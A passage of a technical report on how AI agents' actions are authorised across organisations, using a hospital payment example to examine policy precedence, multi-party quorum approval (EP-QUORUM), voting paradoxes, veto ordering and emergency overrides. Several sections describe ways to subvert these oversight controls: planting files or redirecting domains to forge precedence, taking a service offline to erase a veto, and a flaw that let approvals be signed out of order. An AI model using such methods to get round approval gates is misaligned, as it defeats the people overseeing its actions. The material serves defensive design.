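| Procedures | Both sets apply, and each procedure keeps its organisation's name | "Refund" at the hospital stays separate from "refund" at the charity |
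| Enforcement gates | The strictest matching gate wins | The hospital asks for confirmation and the charity blocks, so the agent cannot pay |

The session receives the handbook and procedures as advice, so the order of precedence determines which advice prevails. The gates check tool calls, and whether a call can run depends on how strict they are.

In this example, the strictest gate lets a charity stop a hospital's payment. The draft allows a gate to be limited to certain working folders, so the charity could prevent this by limiting its gate to the folder where the officer does her charity work. If the charity forgets, the hospital cannot override the block.

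Gates may also be stricter than intended. The draft's minimum set of conditions covers tool names, file paths, text in commands and the number of arguments, but not amounts of money, so the hospital would need an additional condition for its €10,000 threshold. The draft recommends that agents ignore conditions they don't understand. An agent that followed this advice would ignore the threshold and ask for confirmation of every payment.

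#### Conflicts that nobody outranks

These rules do not resolve every conflict. The two handbooks might contain incompatible instructions about how to describe the contractor in public, with no declared order to settle which applies. The agent must then suspend the action and leave a note that only the officer can see. The draft provides no higher authority to decide. If the officer wants the organisations to resolve the conflict, she has to tell each of them about the other. They can then negotiate using a procedure described in a companion draft.

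This rule respects the independence of both organisations, but it puts the burden on the person with the least power to change their policies. She may have to choose between revealing her membership and leaving the task undone. The rule also depends on the agent noticing that two passages of prose conflict, which is harder than comparing two gates.

#### Forged precedence and missing gates

An attacker could benefit from changing which organisation comes first, because this can change which handbook prevails. Reordering cannot remove a gate the agent has already fetched, because the strictest gate wins in any order. Persuading the agent to accept a false main organisation would be worse, because the agent would then fetch its main policies from a service the attacker runs.

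To find the main organisation, the agent first looks for a record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. If that fails, it looks for a file in the working folder, and then for a setting on the computer. Changing the DNS record requires control of the domain, whereas anyone who can write to the folder can plant a file. Morrison therefore forbids the agent from reading the file if the DNS lookup succeeds, and recommends telling the user whenever the file determines the main organisation. He also recommends checking the user's declared order against a cryptographic key tied to the user's identity.

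This protection may fail if someone can change the folder's link to its source-control server, where the project's shared copy is stored. The agent gets the domain to look up from that link, so that person might direct it to a domain of their own with a genuine DNS record. The hospital could avoid this by fixing the permitted domains in the agent's installation.

A missing set of gates can do the same damage as a forged one. If the charity's service is down when the session starts and the agent treats the missing gates as an empty set, it will find no objection from the charity and ask only for the confirmation that the hospital requires. An attacker could then remove the charity's veto by taking its service offline. The draft forbids treating missing gates as empty and requires the connection to that organisation to fail. It is less clear whether the session may continue under the hospital's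 gates alone. Since that would also remove the charity's veto, the safer interpretation is that the agent does not start.

#### What an audit record can reveal

Earlier revisions of the draft sent audit records to every organisation whose policy had contributed to a decision. Morrison withdrew this in August 2026 because the records revealed people's other affiliations. The hospital would have learned that a kidney patients' charity had taken part in a decision about its employee's agent, and might have guessed something about her health.

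Under the current rule, each organisation receives only the records from its own gates. These must not contain a name, a count, a time or anything else from which it could infer that another organisation exists. Replacing the charity's name with a code is not enough, because the hospital would still learn that there was a second organisation. If the agent cannot evaluate a gate without revealing another organisation's existence, it must refuse the action and tell only the user.

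The drawback is that no organisation has the complete record. The hospital would see an unpaid invoice and find nothing in its own log to explain it. The missing entry could itself be a clue, since the hospital knows its own gates and can work out that none of them blocked the payment. Whatever the draft allows the agent to report, the hospital can still see that the contractor hasn't been paid.

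#### How much of the draft exists

Morrison acknowledges that his implementation is partial. Agents can reach the list of procedures and the address for audit records, but not yet the handbook or the gates. The software that would supply policies at the start of a session exists, but no agent session uses it, and he describes the supply of policies as "intent rather than experience". The system does not yet enforce the rules on who may connect, and the flow of audit records is untried.

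The only deployment is a single organisation's service, which Morrison himself operates, so it provides no evidence of how the rules work when two organisations disagree. The reasons for withdrawing the shared records are convincing without that evidence, but the method for settling conflicts needs to be tested between organisations.

### The same word in two zones

All these methods compare one zone's terms with another's, which fails if the zones give the same word different meanings. Bucci and Lu warn that two organisations may interpret the same statement of authority differently and may not notice until someone disputes an action.

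Suppose the hospital marks the contractor as an "approved supplier" because the purchasing department has checked its prices and quality. The bank uses "approved" for recipients whose account ownership it has verified. A decision point that compares only the labels treats the contractor as approved in both zones. If a fraudster has replaced the account number, the labels still match, but the hospital's approval is no evidence of who owns the new account.

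Comparing numbers can be misleading in the same way. The hospital's €50,000 limit might apply to each payment, while a bank's applies to each day's total. Taking the smaller figure gives €50,000, but if the agent pays two €40,000 invoices on the same day, each payment meets the hospital's limit and the second breaks the bank's.

Ibrahim and Li applied their method to a company that used both Google Drive and GitHub, a service for storing program code. The two systems used different vocabularies, so they first translated both into one model, in which GitHub's teams became groups and its repositories became containers, like folders. This is practical when one company controls both sets of permissions. The hospital and the bank would have to agree on the translation, and either could later make it wrong by changing its own definitions.

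Morrison's naming scheme avoids part of the problem, because each procedure keeps its organisation's name and so cannot be confused with another of the same title. The hospital could label its approval "hospital: approved supplier", and the bank would refuse to treat it as its own "approved" unless the two had agreed on a translation. Better still, the hospital could send the facts behind the label: who checked the contractor, what they checked, on what date and for which account number. The bank could then apply its own definition.

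## When is a quorum of approvers enough?

So far, the hospital's finance director has approved payments alone. If a fraudster deceives her, €40,000 can go to the wrong account. If she is ill, nobody can release the money for the dialysis filters. A quorum can reduce both risks by letting several people judge the same payment.

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *k* of the *n* eligible approvers are enough. The finance office could list the finance director, the head of accounts and the treasurer, and require any two. Because all three answer the same question, one can stand in for another, which isn't true of the domains in a conjunctive rule.

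In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "separation of privilege", the idea behind a quorum, among their principles for secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single accident or breach of trust will open it. The two-person rule applies this principle to decisions, so that nobody, however senior, can cause a serious action alone. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) lists the release of nuclear weapons, large treasury payments and changes to the credentials of live systems among the rule's uses.

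### EP-QUORUM, check by check

EP-QUORUM applies the two-person rule to actions that AI agents propose. It is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, dated 6 September 2026 and due to expire on 10 March 2027. Each approver signs the proposed action with a key on their own device. The service responsible for the action then runs the following checks and refuses to carry it out if any check fails.

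| Check | Requirement | What it would stop at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The policy has a known mode, a threshold of at least one and a list of approvers | A damaged policy file that lists nobody |
| Signatures | Every signature in the set is valid | A forged approval from the treasurer |
| Exact action | Every approver signed this action | Reuse of an approval for €40,000 to pay €47,000 |
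| Eligible role | Each approver is on the list in the stated role | An approval from the head of radiology |
| Distinct people | Nobody fills two places or approves their own proposal | Two signatures from the treasurer |
| Distinct keys | Each signature comes from a different key | One phone enrolled under two names |
| Threshold | At least *k* approvers signed | A payment with one approval |
| Order, if the policy requires it | The approvers match the listed order and their stated times increase | A set that puts the finance director before the head of accounts |
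| Time window | Each stated time is close enough to the first, by default within 15 minutes | Completion of yesterday's half-finished approval |

The check for the exact action relies on a companion draft, Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026). The software writes the proposal as a record that includes the amount, currency, recipient's account and the agent that made the proposal. It converts the record to a standard format and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Changing a single digit of the amount produces a different hash, so the old signatures no longer match.

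One invalid signature makes the whole set of approvals fail. For example, if the head of accounts' signature is corrupt, the set fails even though the finance director and the treasurer both signed correctly. The software that collects the approvals must therefore test each one before adding it. The payment service then repeats all the checks, because the collecting software could be faulty or malicious.

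Without the time window, an attacker who found one genuine signature could spend weeks trying to compromise a second officer. The default of 15 minutes makes this harder, but it also means that two busy officers must both respond within that time. The check compares only the times stated in the approvals, which someone could falsify, so Schrock requires the payment service to check expiry against a trusted clock.

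An ordered 2-of-3 rule accepts only the first two people on the list, so the third adds no cover for absences. For example, if the head of accounts is first and is on holiday, the treasurer in third place cannot fill in.

The payment service must also get the policy from a source it trusts. Otherwise an attacker could submit one genuine signature with a forged policy that requires only one. Each signature covers a hash of the policy as well as the action, so an approval collected under an old 1-of-3 rule does not count under a new 2-of-3 rule.

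Someone could still try to combine signatures from two attempts at the same payment. Suppose only the finance director approves on Monday, and only the treasurer approves on Tuesday. The companion draft's newest format gives each attempt a new random value that every approver signs, so Monday's signature is not valid for Tuesday's attempt.

Passing the checks is evidence of approval but does not by itself permit the payment. In the hospital's case, it would turn the finance office's "approval required" into a permit but leave the data protection office's decision unchanged. An approver can also sign a refusal, which is final for that authorisation and leaves a record of who objected.

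### The chain that approvers could sign backwards

The hospital may want the head of accounts to check an invoice before the finance director approves it. The times stated in the approvals cannot prove this order, so the draft has a stronger option that links the approvals in a chain. The July 2026 version contained a flaw.

In that version, each approver after the first signed a text that included a hash of the previous approver's text. Schrock claimed that nobody, not even the system's operator, could then reorder or backdate an approval without invalidating a signature. But the hash covered only the text that the previous approver was supposed to sign, not the signature. The software could write all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in the wrong order:

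1. It writes the head of accounts' text and computes the hash.
2. It puts this hash into the finance director's text.
3. The finance director signs.
4. The head of accounts signs, perhaps after hearing that the director has already agreed.
5. The software presents the two approvals in the required order, and every check passes.

The September version hashes the complete approval, including the signature. If *S* is the previous approver's signed record in a standard format, the next approver's text must contain

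link(*S*) = SHA-256(*label* ‖ 0 ‖ *S*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins pieces of text, 0 is a separator, and the label identifies this version of the chain. Nobody can compute link(*S*) until the head of accounts has signed, so the finance director's signature has to come afterwards.

The repair proves only that one signature depends on another, not when either officer signed or whether the finance director read the earlier approval. Changing the label on old chains does not convert them, so the officers would have to sign again.

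Schrock does not claim to have a formal proof of the new chain. Programs in JavaScript, Python and Go check the same test cases, but one team wrote all three, so a misunderstanding by the team could affect them all. Since the earlier error persisted through several published versions, a hospital that depends on the order of approvals should wait for someone outside the team to review the repair.

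### Why combining shares of a secret is not approval

Some systems enforce a *k*-of-*n* rule by splitting a secret key into shares. For a 2-of-3 rule, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each officer could hold one other point on that line. Any two officers can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, while a single point fits every possible key.

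Splitting the key protects it against theft, because a thief needs two shares. But reconstructing the key proves only that somebody combined enough shares. If two officers keep their shares on the same server, a program can combine them and send the payment without anyone reading the invoice. The reconstructed key is also the same for a €40,000 payment as for a €4 million one, while a signature under EP-QUORUM covers one action.

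Schrock therefore forbids describing shared custody of a secret as EP-QUORUM authorisation unless each person who holds a share also reviews and signs the action in the normal way.

### How many approvers?

Suppose each officer would wrongly approve a bad payment 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a bad payment gets through if exactly two officers make the mistake, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

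3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three approvers each wrongly approve 10% of bad requests, and their mistakes are independent, a 2-of-3 rule approves 2.8% of bad requests. Under a 3-of-3 rule, all three must make the mistake, so the rate falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%.

The same calculation shows how often the officers can act at all. If each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three are available 97.2% of the time:

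3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

All three are available only 72.9% of the time. In general, if each of *n* people does something with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them do it is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*.

The table compares several rules. The third column assumes that all the officers rely on the same evidence for a fifth of bad payments, and so reach the same judgment on them, but judge the rest independently. The fourth column assumes that they always reach the same judgment.

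| Rule | Bad payments approved, independent | One fifth of judgments shared | All judgments shared | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% | 23.7% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 10% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% | 72.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 10% | 99.1% |

With independent officers, 2-of-3 is safer and more available than one approver. Moving to 3-of-3 prevents 27 more bad payments in every 1,000 attempts, but more than a quarter of legitimate payments would have to wait for someone who is away. The delay might be worthwhile for a payment that nobody can recover, but not for dialysis filters the hospital needs by Friday.

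The 3-of-5 rule looks better than 2-of-3 in every column except the one where all judgments are shared. However, the hospital would need five people who understand the invoices, and the calculation assumes that the two extra officers are as careful as the first three.

Perfect correlation removes the safety gain. If a forged invoice that fools one officer fools them all, every rule in the table approves 10% of bad payments. Even when the officers share only a fifth of their judgments, the error rate under 3-of-3 is 21 times as high as it would be if they were independent.

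Absences can coincide too. If the three officers attend the same meeting every Friday morning, no quorum is available then, whatever the table shows. An independent approver in another department could help if she can judge the payment.

The officers' judgments are likely to overlap if they all read the purchasing agent's summary. The hospital could have them check different sources instead. For example, the head of accounts could compare the invoice with the purchase order while the treasurer calls the supplier on a number from the hospital's own register.

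One of the draft's safeguards may make the officers' decisions less independent. A dishonest system could show each officer a different version of the request, so Schrock recommends reporting any differences between the texts they signed. For high-value ordered approvals, he also recommends showing each officer the earlier decisions. This makes it harder to mislead the officers separately, but the treasurer may be reluctant to refuse something the finance director has already approved. The hospital could reduce this pressure by also showing the earlier officers' evidence and doubts.

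The figures also apply to a single attempt. If an agent can propose the same bad payment ten times, and the officers judge it afresh each time, the chance that a 2-of-3 rule approves it at least once is

1 − 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

A refusal under EP-QUORUM is final for only one authorisation, so the hospital also needs to recognise when the same payment is proposed again. It could then show the officers the earlier refusal or block further attempts until someone has investigated.

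### When a minority passes a vote

A quorum can give a misleading result if an organisation counts votes in two stages. Suppose the hospital belongs to a group of three sites that share the contract for dialysis filters. Three officers vote at each site, their majority decides the site's vote, and a majority of sites decides whether to pay.

| Site | Officers who approve | Officers who refuse | Site's vote |
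|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 | Approve |
| South | 2 | 1 | Approve |
| West | 0 | 3 | Refuse |
| Total | 4 | 5 | Approve, by two sites to one |

The payment passes even though five of the nine officers refused it, because the narrow majorities at North and South each count as much as West's unanimous refusal.

This is a known problem in politics. In *Nested Majorities*, Elster (2009) describes an assembly with groups of 600, 300 and 300 members. A bare majority in each of the two smaller groups can carry a proposal with 302 votes, even if the other 898 members oppose it. Wodak (2024) writes in *Which Majority Should Rule?* that a side can win a large election with just over 25% of the vote, by winning slightly more than half the votes in slightly more than half the districts. A third stage makes this worse. If each site had three departments with three officers each, eight votes out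 of 27 could be enough.

The simplest remedy is to count all nine officers together and require at least five. Wodak also describes keeping the districts but weighting each result by the margin of victory. At the hospital, North and South would each count for 1 in favour and West for 3 against, so the payment would fail. EP-QUORUM avoids the problem if the group puts all nine officers on one list, but the problem could return if the group's software treats each site's completed quorum as a single vote.

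Voting by site can still make sense if each site pays from its own budget and should have an equal say. The vote would then protect each site's interests rather than measure how many officers think the payment is correct.

Two-stage voting can also make a proposal too easy to block. In 1784, the Continental Congress, the early US legislature, complained that many states sent only two delegates. If the two disagreed, their state could not support a measure. In a resolution that Elster quotes, Congress calculated that if all 13 states sent two delegates, five of the 26 could defeat any measure that needed nine states. It recommended that each state send at least three.

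The hospital group would have the same problem with two officers at each site. If one officer at North and one at South refused, neither site could approve, so two of the six officers would have stopped the payment.

### When the group accepts every reason but not the payment

Voting on the reasons for a payment can give a different result from voting on the payment itself. Suppose the officers agree that the hospital should pay only if the filters arrived, the price matches the contract and the account belongs to the supplier. If each officer doubts a different one of these conditions, they will all vote against the payment, even though each condition could pass a separate vote with only one officer opposed.

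| Officer | Filters arrived? | Price correct? | Supplier's account? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of accounts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treasurer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the three officers accepts each premise, but all three refuse the payment. If the approval form has a box for each premise and the software pays once every box has two ticks, the hospital makes the payment anyway.

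The pattern comes from an example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), where three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three agree that the danger is serious, two that the device works and two that they can afford the loss, but nobody accepts all three points. The majority's judgments contradict each other even though each worker's are consistent.

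Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of rational individual judgments, treat all people alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. An organisation has to give up one of these conditions. For example, it can let votes on the premises determine the conclusion, or it can vote only on the conclusion.

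For approving payments, voting on the conclusion is safer than voting on each premise. An officer who would pay accepts all three premises, so if at least *k* officers would pay, each premise has at least *k* supporters. A vote on the conclusion therefore never approves a payment that votes on the premises would reject. As the table shows, each premise can have *k* supporters even when fewer than *k* officers would pay.

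EP-QUORUM counts votes on the conclusion, since each approver signs the whole action. This may block a good payment. All three officers could refuse for different mistaken reasons, and a count of refusals would not show that their reasons differed. If they recorded their reasons, someone could resolve the doubts by calling the warehouse, reading the contract and checking the supplier register.

Voting separately on each premise is more reasonable when the premises require different expertise. Even then, a majority should not decide whether the filters arrived if only the warehouse manager has seen them. The hospital could instead assign each premise to someone who can verify it and require all three confirmations, which is a conjunctive rule rather than a quorum.

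### What counting signatures cannot prevent

Two officers who agree to pay a fictitious supplier can satisfy every check in a 2-of-3 rule. Schrock acknowledges that EP-QUORUM does not prevent collusion between enough approvers, or coercion of all of them, and forbids implementers to claim otherwise. He responds that each approval leaves a signature under a named approver's key, which may deter people and helps investigators afterwards. The signatures are less useful if the officers and the money are already abroad.

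Collusion can become easier if the hospital adds officers to the list without raising the threshold. Three officers form three possible pairs, whereas five form ten, so a dishonest officer has more chances of finding a partner. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 avoids this by requiring a third conspirator.

#### Approver fatigue

People who approve too many requests may stop reading them. If the hospital sent 60 invoices a day to a quorum of two, its officers would make at least 120 decisions a day, most of them about ordinary purchases. Schrock therefore limits quorums to rare actions with serious consequences. The hospital could keep a single approver for routine invoices and use a quorum when a supplier's bank account changes, since fraudsters often try to redirect payments that way.

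He also recommends monitoring how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse. The payment service may discount an approval that someone gave a few seconds after opening the request. These times come from the software that collects the approvals, so the service should give them little weight unless the operator has signed the record. A signature at least lets others detect later changes.

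The measures are useful but easy to misread. An officer can leave an invoice open for ten minutes and then approve it without reading it, and a low refusal rate may mean that most of the payments were fine. The hospital would learn more by occasionally inserting a test invoice with a known error and seeing whether the officers catch it.

#### Diffused responsibility

Adding approvers can make each of them less careful. The treasurer and the head of accounts may each assume that the other has checked the bank details. Schrock warns that a quorum can then do harm, because no member feels that the decision depends on them. As with fatigue, he advises using quorums sparingly and monitoring how people review requests instead of assuming that more signatures mean more scrutiny.

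It takes surprisingly little carelessness to cancel the benefit. Suppose a finance director who decides alone wrongly approves 10% of bad payments, but each officer in a group of three wrongly approves 20%. Even if their mistakes are independent, the error rate under a 2-of-3 rule is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

That is slightly worse than one careful director. Giving each officer a specific check, such as the account number or the delivery, could help, because no officer could then assume that someone else had done theirs.

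#### One person with several identities

The draft's checks compare identifiers and keys, so they can't confirm that two approvals came from different people. They catch a treasurer who signs twice under one name or enrols the same key under two names, but not one who uses two names and two devices.

Schrock leaves this problem to the approver directory, which records who holds each key. The companion draft treats proving someone's real-world identity as out of scope and has the directory's operator vouch for the link between an identifier and a person. The hospital's personnel department could enrol officers in person and remove their keys when they leave. No approver should control the directory, because anyone who can enrol officers can create the quorum they need.

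The rule against approving one's own proposal may not exclude the person who gave the instruction, because the initiator, in the draft's terms, is typically the AI agent. If the treasurer tells the purchasing agent to pay an invoice and the record names only the agent as initiator, she may still count as one of the two approvers. The hospital should exclude both the agent and the person who instructed it.

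### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires two-person verification for one type of system, remote biometric identification. According to paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

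The European Commission's *Recital 17* explains that these systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Software that only confirms someone is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint check at a door, does not count. The hospital's purchasing agent would therefore fall outside this rule. If the hospital lawfully used cameras to look for a missing patient by matching faces against a database, two trained employees would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

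The two-person requirement has an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception could remove the second check when a false match has serious consequences, such as an arrest.

The law is also less strict than EP-QUORUM about who may take part. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from one or more organisations and to include the person operating the system. So an employee who ran the search for the missing patient could be one of the two. Because verification must be separate, the second person should still examine the match and not just countersign.

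The rule will not apply to this category of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

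## In what order should vetoes, ranks and quorums apply?

The hospital uses several of these rules at once. Its finance office decides by quorum, its data protection office has a veto, and its software may rank policies by number. Suppose the finance director and the treasurer have signed the €40,000 payment, which satisfies the 2-of-3 rule, but the delivery list still contains patient names and the supplier has no exception allowing it to receive them.

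| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Veto first, then quorum | The payment stops before the officers review it |
| Quorum first, then veto | The payment stops after two officers have reviewed it |
| Quorum first, and its result is final | The agent pays and the names leave the hospital |
| Highest rank first, then only that policy's quorum | The agent pays if finance ranks above data protection; otherwise the payment stops |

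The first two orders always produce the same decision on the same payment, because the payment has to pass both tests either way. Order changes the decision only if one rule can end the evaluation with a permit, or if the payment changes between the tests.

The order also affects how much work people do. Checking the veto first saves the officers from reviewing payments that cannot go ahead. The opposite order makes sense if a lawyer needs an hour to check the list, while finance needs only a minute to review a payment and refuses many of them.

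The fourth order appears in the documentation for Ripple Custody, software that institutions use to hold digital assets such as Bitcoin. Each policy has a rank from 0 to 1000. The software finds the policies that match a request, selects the one with the highest rank and applies only that policy's approval steps. If the hospital used this method and ranked its finance policy at 500 and the data protection denial at 400, the denial would have no effect.

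The hospital could avoid this by making data protection part of the finance policy. In Ripple's software, for example, one approval step can require consent from two groups, such as compliance and risk. But the hospital's data protection office would then have to approve every payment instead of objecting to a few, unless it had a program approve payments on its behalf.

### Deny, approve, allow

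In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a policy engine for companies' AI systems that ranks deny above approve and approve above allow. "Approve" means that approval is required, so this is the same ranking as deny, escalate, allow. If no policy matches, the engine denies the action. Under these rules, the hospital's payment stops however many finance officers have signed.

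However, the paper describes this order in two incompatible ways. Its formal model compares the policies' priority numbers first and uses the ranking of deny, approve and allow only to break ties. In its section on the policy language, a denial beats a permit, with no mention of priority. If the platform operator's permit has priority 100 and every other policy has 50, the agent pays under the first description but stops under the second, so only the second gives the data protection office a veto.

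*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) reverses the last two steps. Its approval gate applies denials first, then permits, and sends whatever remains to a person.

| Policies that match | Deny, approve, allow | Deny, allow, then ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| A denial and a permit | Deny | Deny |
| A permit and a demand for approval | Approval required | Permit |
| None | Deny | Approval required |

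The approval gate is meant to reduce approver fatigue and suits a single team that writes permits only for harmless, reversible actions. In the hospital, the platform operator's general permit for the payment tool would let the agent skip the finance office's approval. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit its permit to payments of €10,000 or less.

Raghav and colleagues also let a policy attach an obligation to remove personal data. The engine carries out obligations after it decides, so removing the data cannot reverse the data protection office's denial of a payment. The office could instead permit the payment on condition that the software removes the names, but the finance officers would then have approved a list that differs from the one the agent sends.

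### When every correction cancels the approvals

Removing the names satisfies the data protection office but changes the action. Under EP-QUORUM, each signature covers the exact action, so the finance director and the treasurer have to sign again.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to a record of which objects an action may change, how it may change them and what must stay the same. If someone approves an invoice and the hospital then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment. Each approval works only once. If the software crashes after claiming an approval, that approval still counts as used, so the software cannot pay the invoice twice after restarting.

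These protections are sensible, but together with several vetoes they can keep a payment from ever going ahead:

1. Two officers sign, and the data protection office denies the payment because the list contains names.
2. Staff remove the names. The head of accounts now refuses to sign because she cannot match the boxes to the orders.
3. Staff add patient numbers. The data protection office denies the payment because the numbers identify patients.
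4. Staff remove the numbers, which returns the payment to step 2.

Let *D*(*x*) be the payment *x* after the data protection office's correction, and *F*(*x*) the payment after finance's. The payment can go ahead only in a version that neither office would change:

*D*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) = *x*

If no such version exists, there is no payment both offices would accept, so more rounds of signing cannot help. The problem is harder to notice than an ordinary deadlock because each round looks like progress.

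Outside changes can have a similar effect even when the offices agree. Suppose something relevant to the approval changes at random times, on average once per eight-hour working day. If collecting the signatures takes the whole day, the chance that nothing changes is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%, so the hospital needs 2.7 attempts on average. If the officers sign within 15 minutes, the chance rises to about 97%.

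#### Settling the content first

The simplest remedy is to finish correcting the payment before asking anyone to sign it. The software checks the list, staff remove the names, and the officers then review a version that nobody may edit. Just before the payment is made, the system checks the vetoes again in case a policy or the vendor's status has changed.

This solves the original problem, since the officers never see the names. It does not by itself prevent the longer loop, because the head of accounts discovers her problem only when she reviews the list. To prevent that, each office would have to state beforehand what it needs from the document. Finance might then ask for order numbers, which would let the head of accounts match the boxes without identifying patients to the supplier.

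#### Signing separate parts

The officers could sign only the amount, the account and the invoice number, and leave the attachment to the data protection office. Removing names from the attachment would then not invalidate their signatures.

Someone could attach a different list to an approved payment. An officer who used the original list to confirm the delivery would then have approved the payment on evidence that has changed. Separate signatures therefore work only if the officers do not rely on the attachment.

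Alternatively, they could approve a specific correction in advance, such as "remove the patient names and change nothing else". The software would need a reliable way to compare the two versions.

#### Limiting the number of rounds

If a correction may only delete entries, a list with 30 entries can be corrected at most 30 times. The loop above continued because staff could add patient numbers after removing names. The hospital could treat any addition as a new proposal, but someone could still submit one after another.

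The system can also store a fingerprint of each rejected version and alert both offices to a cycle if staff submit the same version again. A changed date would produce a different fingerprint and hide the cycle, so a limit on rounds is still useful. After three rounds, for example, the system could send the payment to someone with authority over both offices.

### All, any or a person

Besanson's SARC also sends such dead ends to a person. Designers declare whether each class of action needs all the relevant principals or any one of them, and if they choose "any", they must specify a test of who qualifies. A silent fallback to "any" would let an agent act with only part of the authority it needs. If an undeclared rule seems to apply at run time, the system must escalate.

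SARC has no separate rule for two out of three. The hospital could count the finance office's completed quorum as one authority and require all of the following:

- the finance quorum
- the data protection office

The order of calculation matters when "any" applies. SARC first combines the principals' authority and then restricts the result to what every agent in the chain may do. Suppose either the medical director or the finance director may authorise an urgent purchase. If *A* and *B* are the payments that each may authorise, and *C* is what the payment sub-agent may send, the sub-agent may make the payments in

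(*A* ∪ *B*) ∩ *C*

The sub-agent's limit is €45,000, so neither director can make it pay €60,000. If the designer wrote *A* ∪ (*B* ∩ *C*) instead, the limit would apply only to the finance director's authority, and the medical director could exceed it.

Escalation also takes time. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, SARC sent an average of about 160 of every 1,000 orders to a person, which adds up to about 16 hours of review at the assumed six minutes each. The simulation's two reviewers were busy only about 42% of the time, but waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. The number of escalations follows largely from the assumption that 13.5% of orders came from new suppliers who needed review, so a hospital would have to measure its own escalation rate.

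An escalated order also needs a safe result if nobody answers. SARC denies the new-supplier orders by default, which would not suit an urgent payment.

### Precedence by type of conflict

A single ranking of offices may be too crude, since the finance office knows more about spending limits and the data protection office knows more about patient records. Sempf (2026), in *The Arbitration Patterns*, proposes a composition contract, an agreement on how two authorities resolve their conflicts. The contract can give one authority precedence on transaction limits and the other on data handling. If neither has agreed to defer, both must permit the action.

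According to Sempf's *Authority Graph Formalisation* (2026), the contract also states which conditions must always hold and what each authority continues to decide alone.

The engine first checks for uncertainty and halts if the system has marked any relevant information as unconfirmed. It then applies the most specific policy within each domain. If two domains conflict, the contract either gives one precedence or requires both to agree. *Cross-Domain Governance* adds a final check that no contract can override, such as requiring an irreversible action to leave an audit trail.

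A difficulty with this method is that when an action fits two categories, whoever classifies it can decide which policy prevails. The hospital's invoice is both a transaction and a transfer of data. If the software files it under transactions, the finance policy prevails and the names leave the hospital, but if the software files it under data handling, the data protection policy prevails.

A better contract would split the decision to pay into two questions. Finance decides whether the amount is acceptable, data protection decides whether the hospital may send the attachment, and the agent pays only if both answers are yes. Precedence then settles disagreements within each question but cannot override a veto on the other.

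Sempf measures a policy's specificity by counting its conditions and limits, but a policy with five trivial conditions can cover more actions than one with a single narrow condition. He also equates requiring both authorities to permit an action with XACML's deny-overrides, but deny-overrides allows the action if one authority permits it and the other is silent. Sempf reports that working software implements his patterns, which shows that a program can carry them out but not that they resolve real disputes well.

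### Emergency overrides

An emergency override lets the hospital act despite a denial, but some designs don't allow one. Under AgentBound, for example, no approval can override a denial, so the hospital would have to change the policy.

Ripple's *Breakglass policy* describes an override for a system in which no single administrator can reconfigure everything. It gives three examples of when an institution might need one:

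- A court orders it to freeze an account against the client's policies.
- A faulty policy locks everyone out of a feature.
- Users lose the keys they need to complete an approval.

The override forces a lower part of the organisation to carry out a request even if its own policies forbid it. Ripple suggests ranks from 900 to 1000 for override policies, with a high quorum and a narrow set of request types. The software selects the highest-ranked policy before it counts approvals, which was dangerous for ordinary payments but is useful here.

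#### Who may invoke it?

SARC's example of an emergency exception lets any senior clinician authorise it, which is fast but gives one person a lot of power. Ripple's high quorum is harder to abuse but also harder to assemble at night. If the override depends on the same people whose keys are lost, nobody can use it in the emergency it is meant for.

For an override, the hospital could require two people from a separate emergency list, such as the medical director on duty and a senior manager, neither of whom should be the person who asked the agent to pay. The hospital should also test the procedure in advance, because an outdated phone number or a lost key can prevent an override.

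#### Which denials can it lift?

An override should specify the denial it lifts. Suppose the platform operator's rule against an old file format blocks an urgent payment for filters. The emergency approvers could lift that rule and leave the checks for patient names and duplicate invoices in place.

When one policy is selected by rank, an override replaces every lower-ranked policy for that request, so an approver who wants to bypass the file-format rule may also bypass the data protection office. A meta-policy that ranks an exception above one named prohibition is safer.

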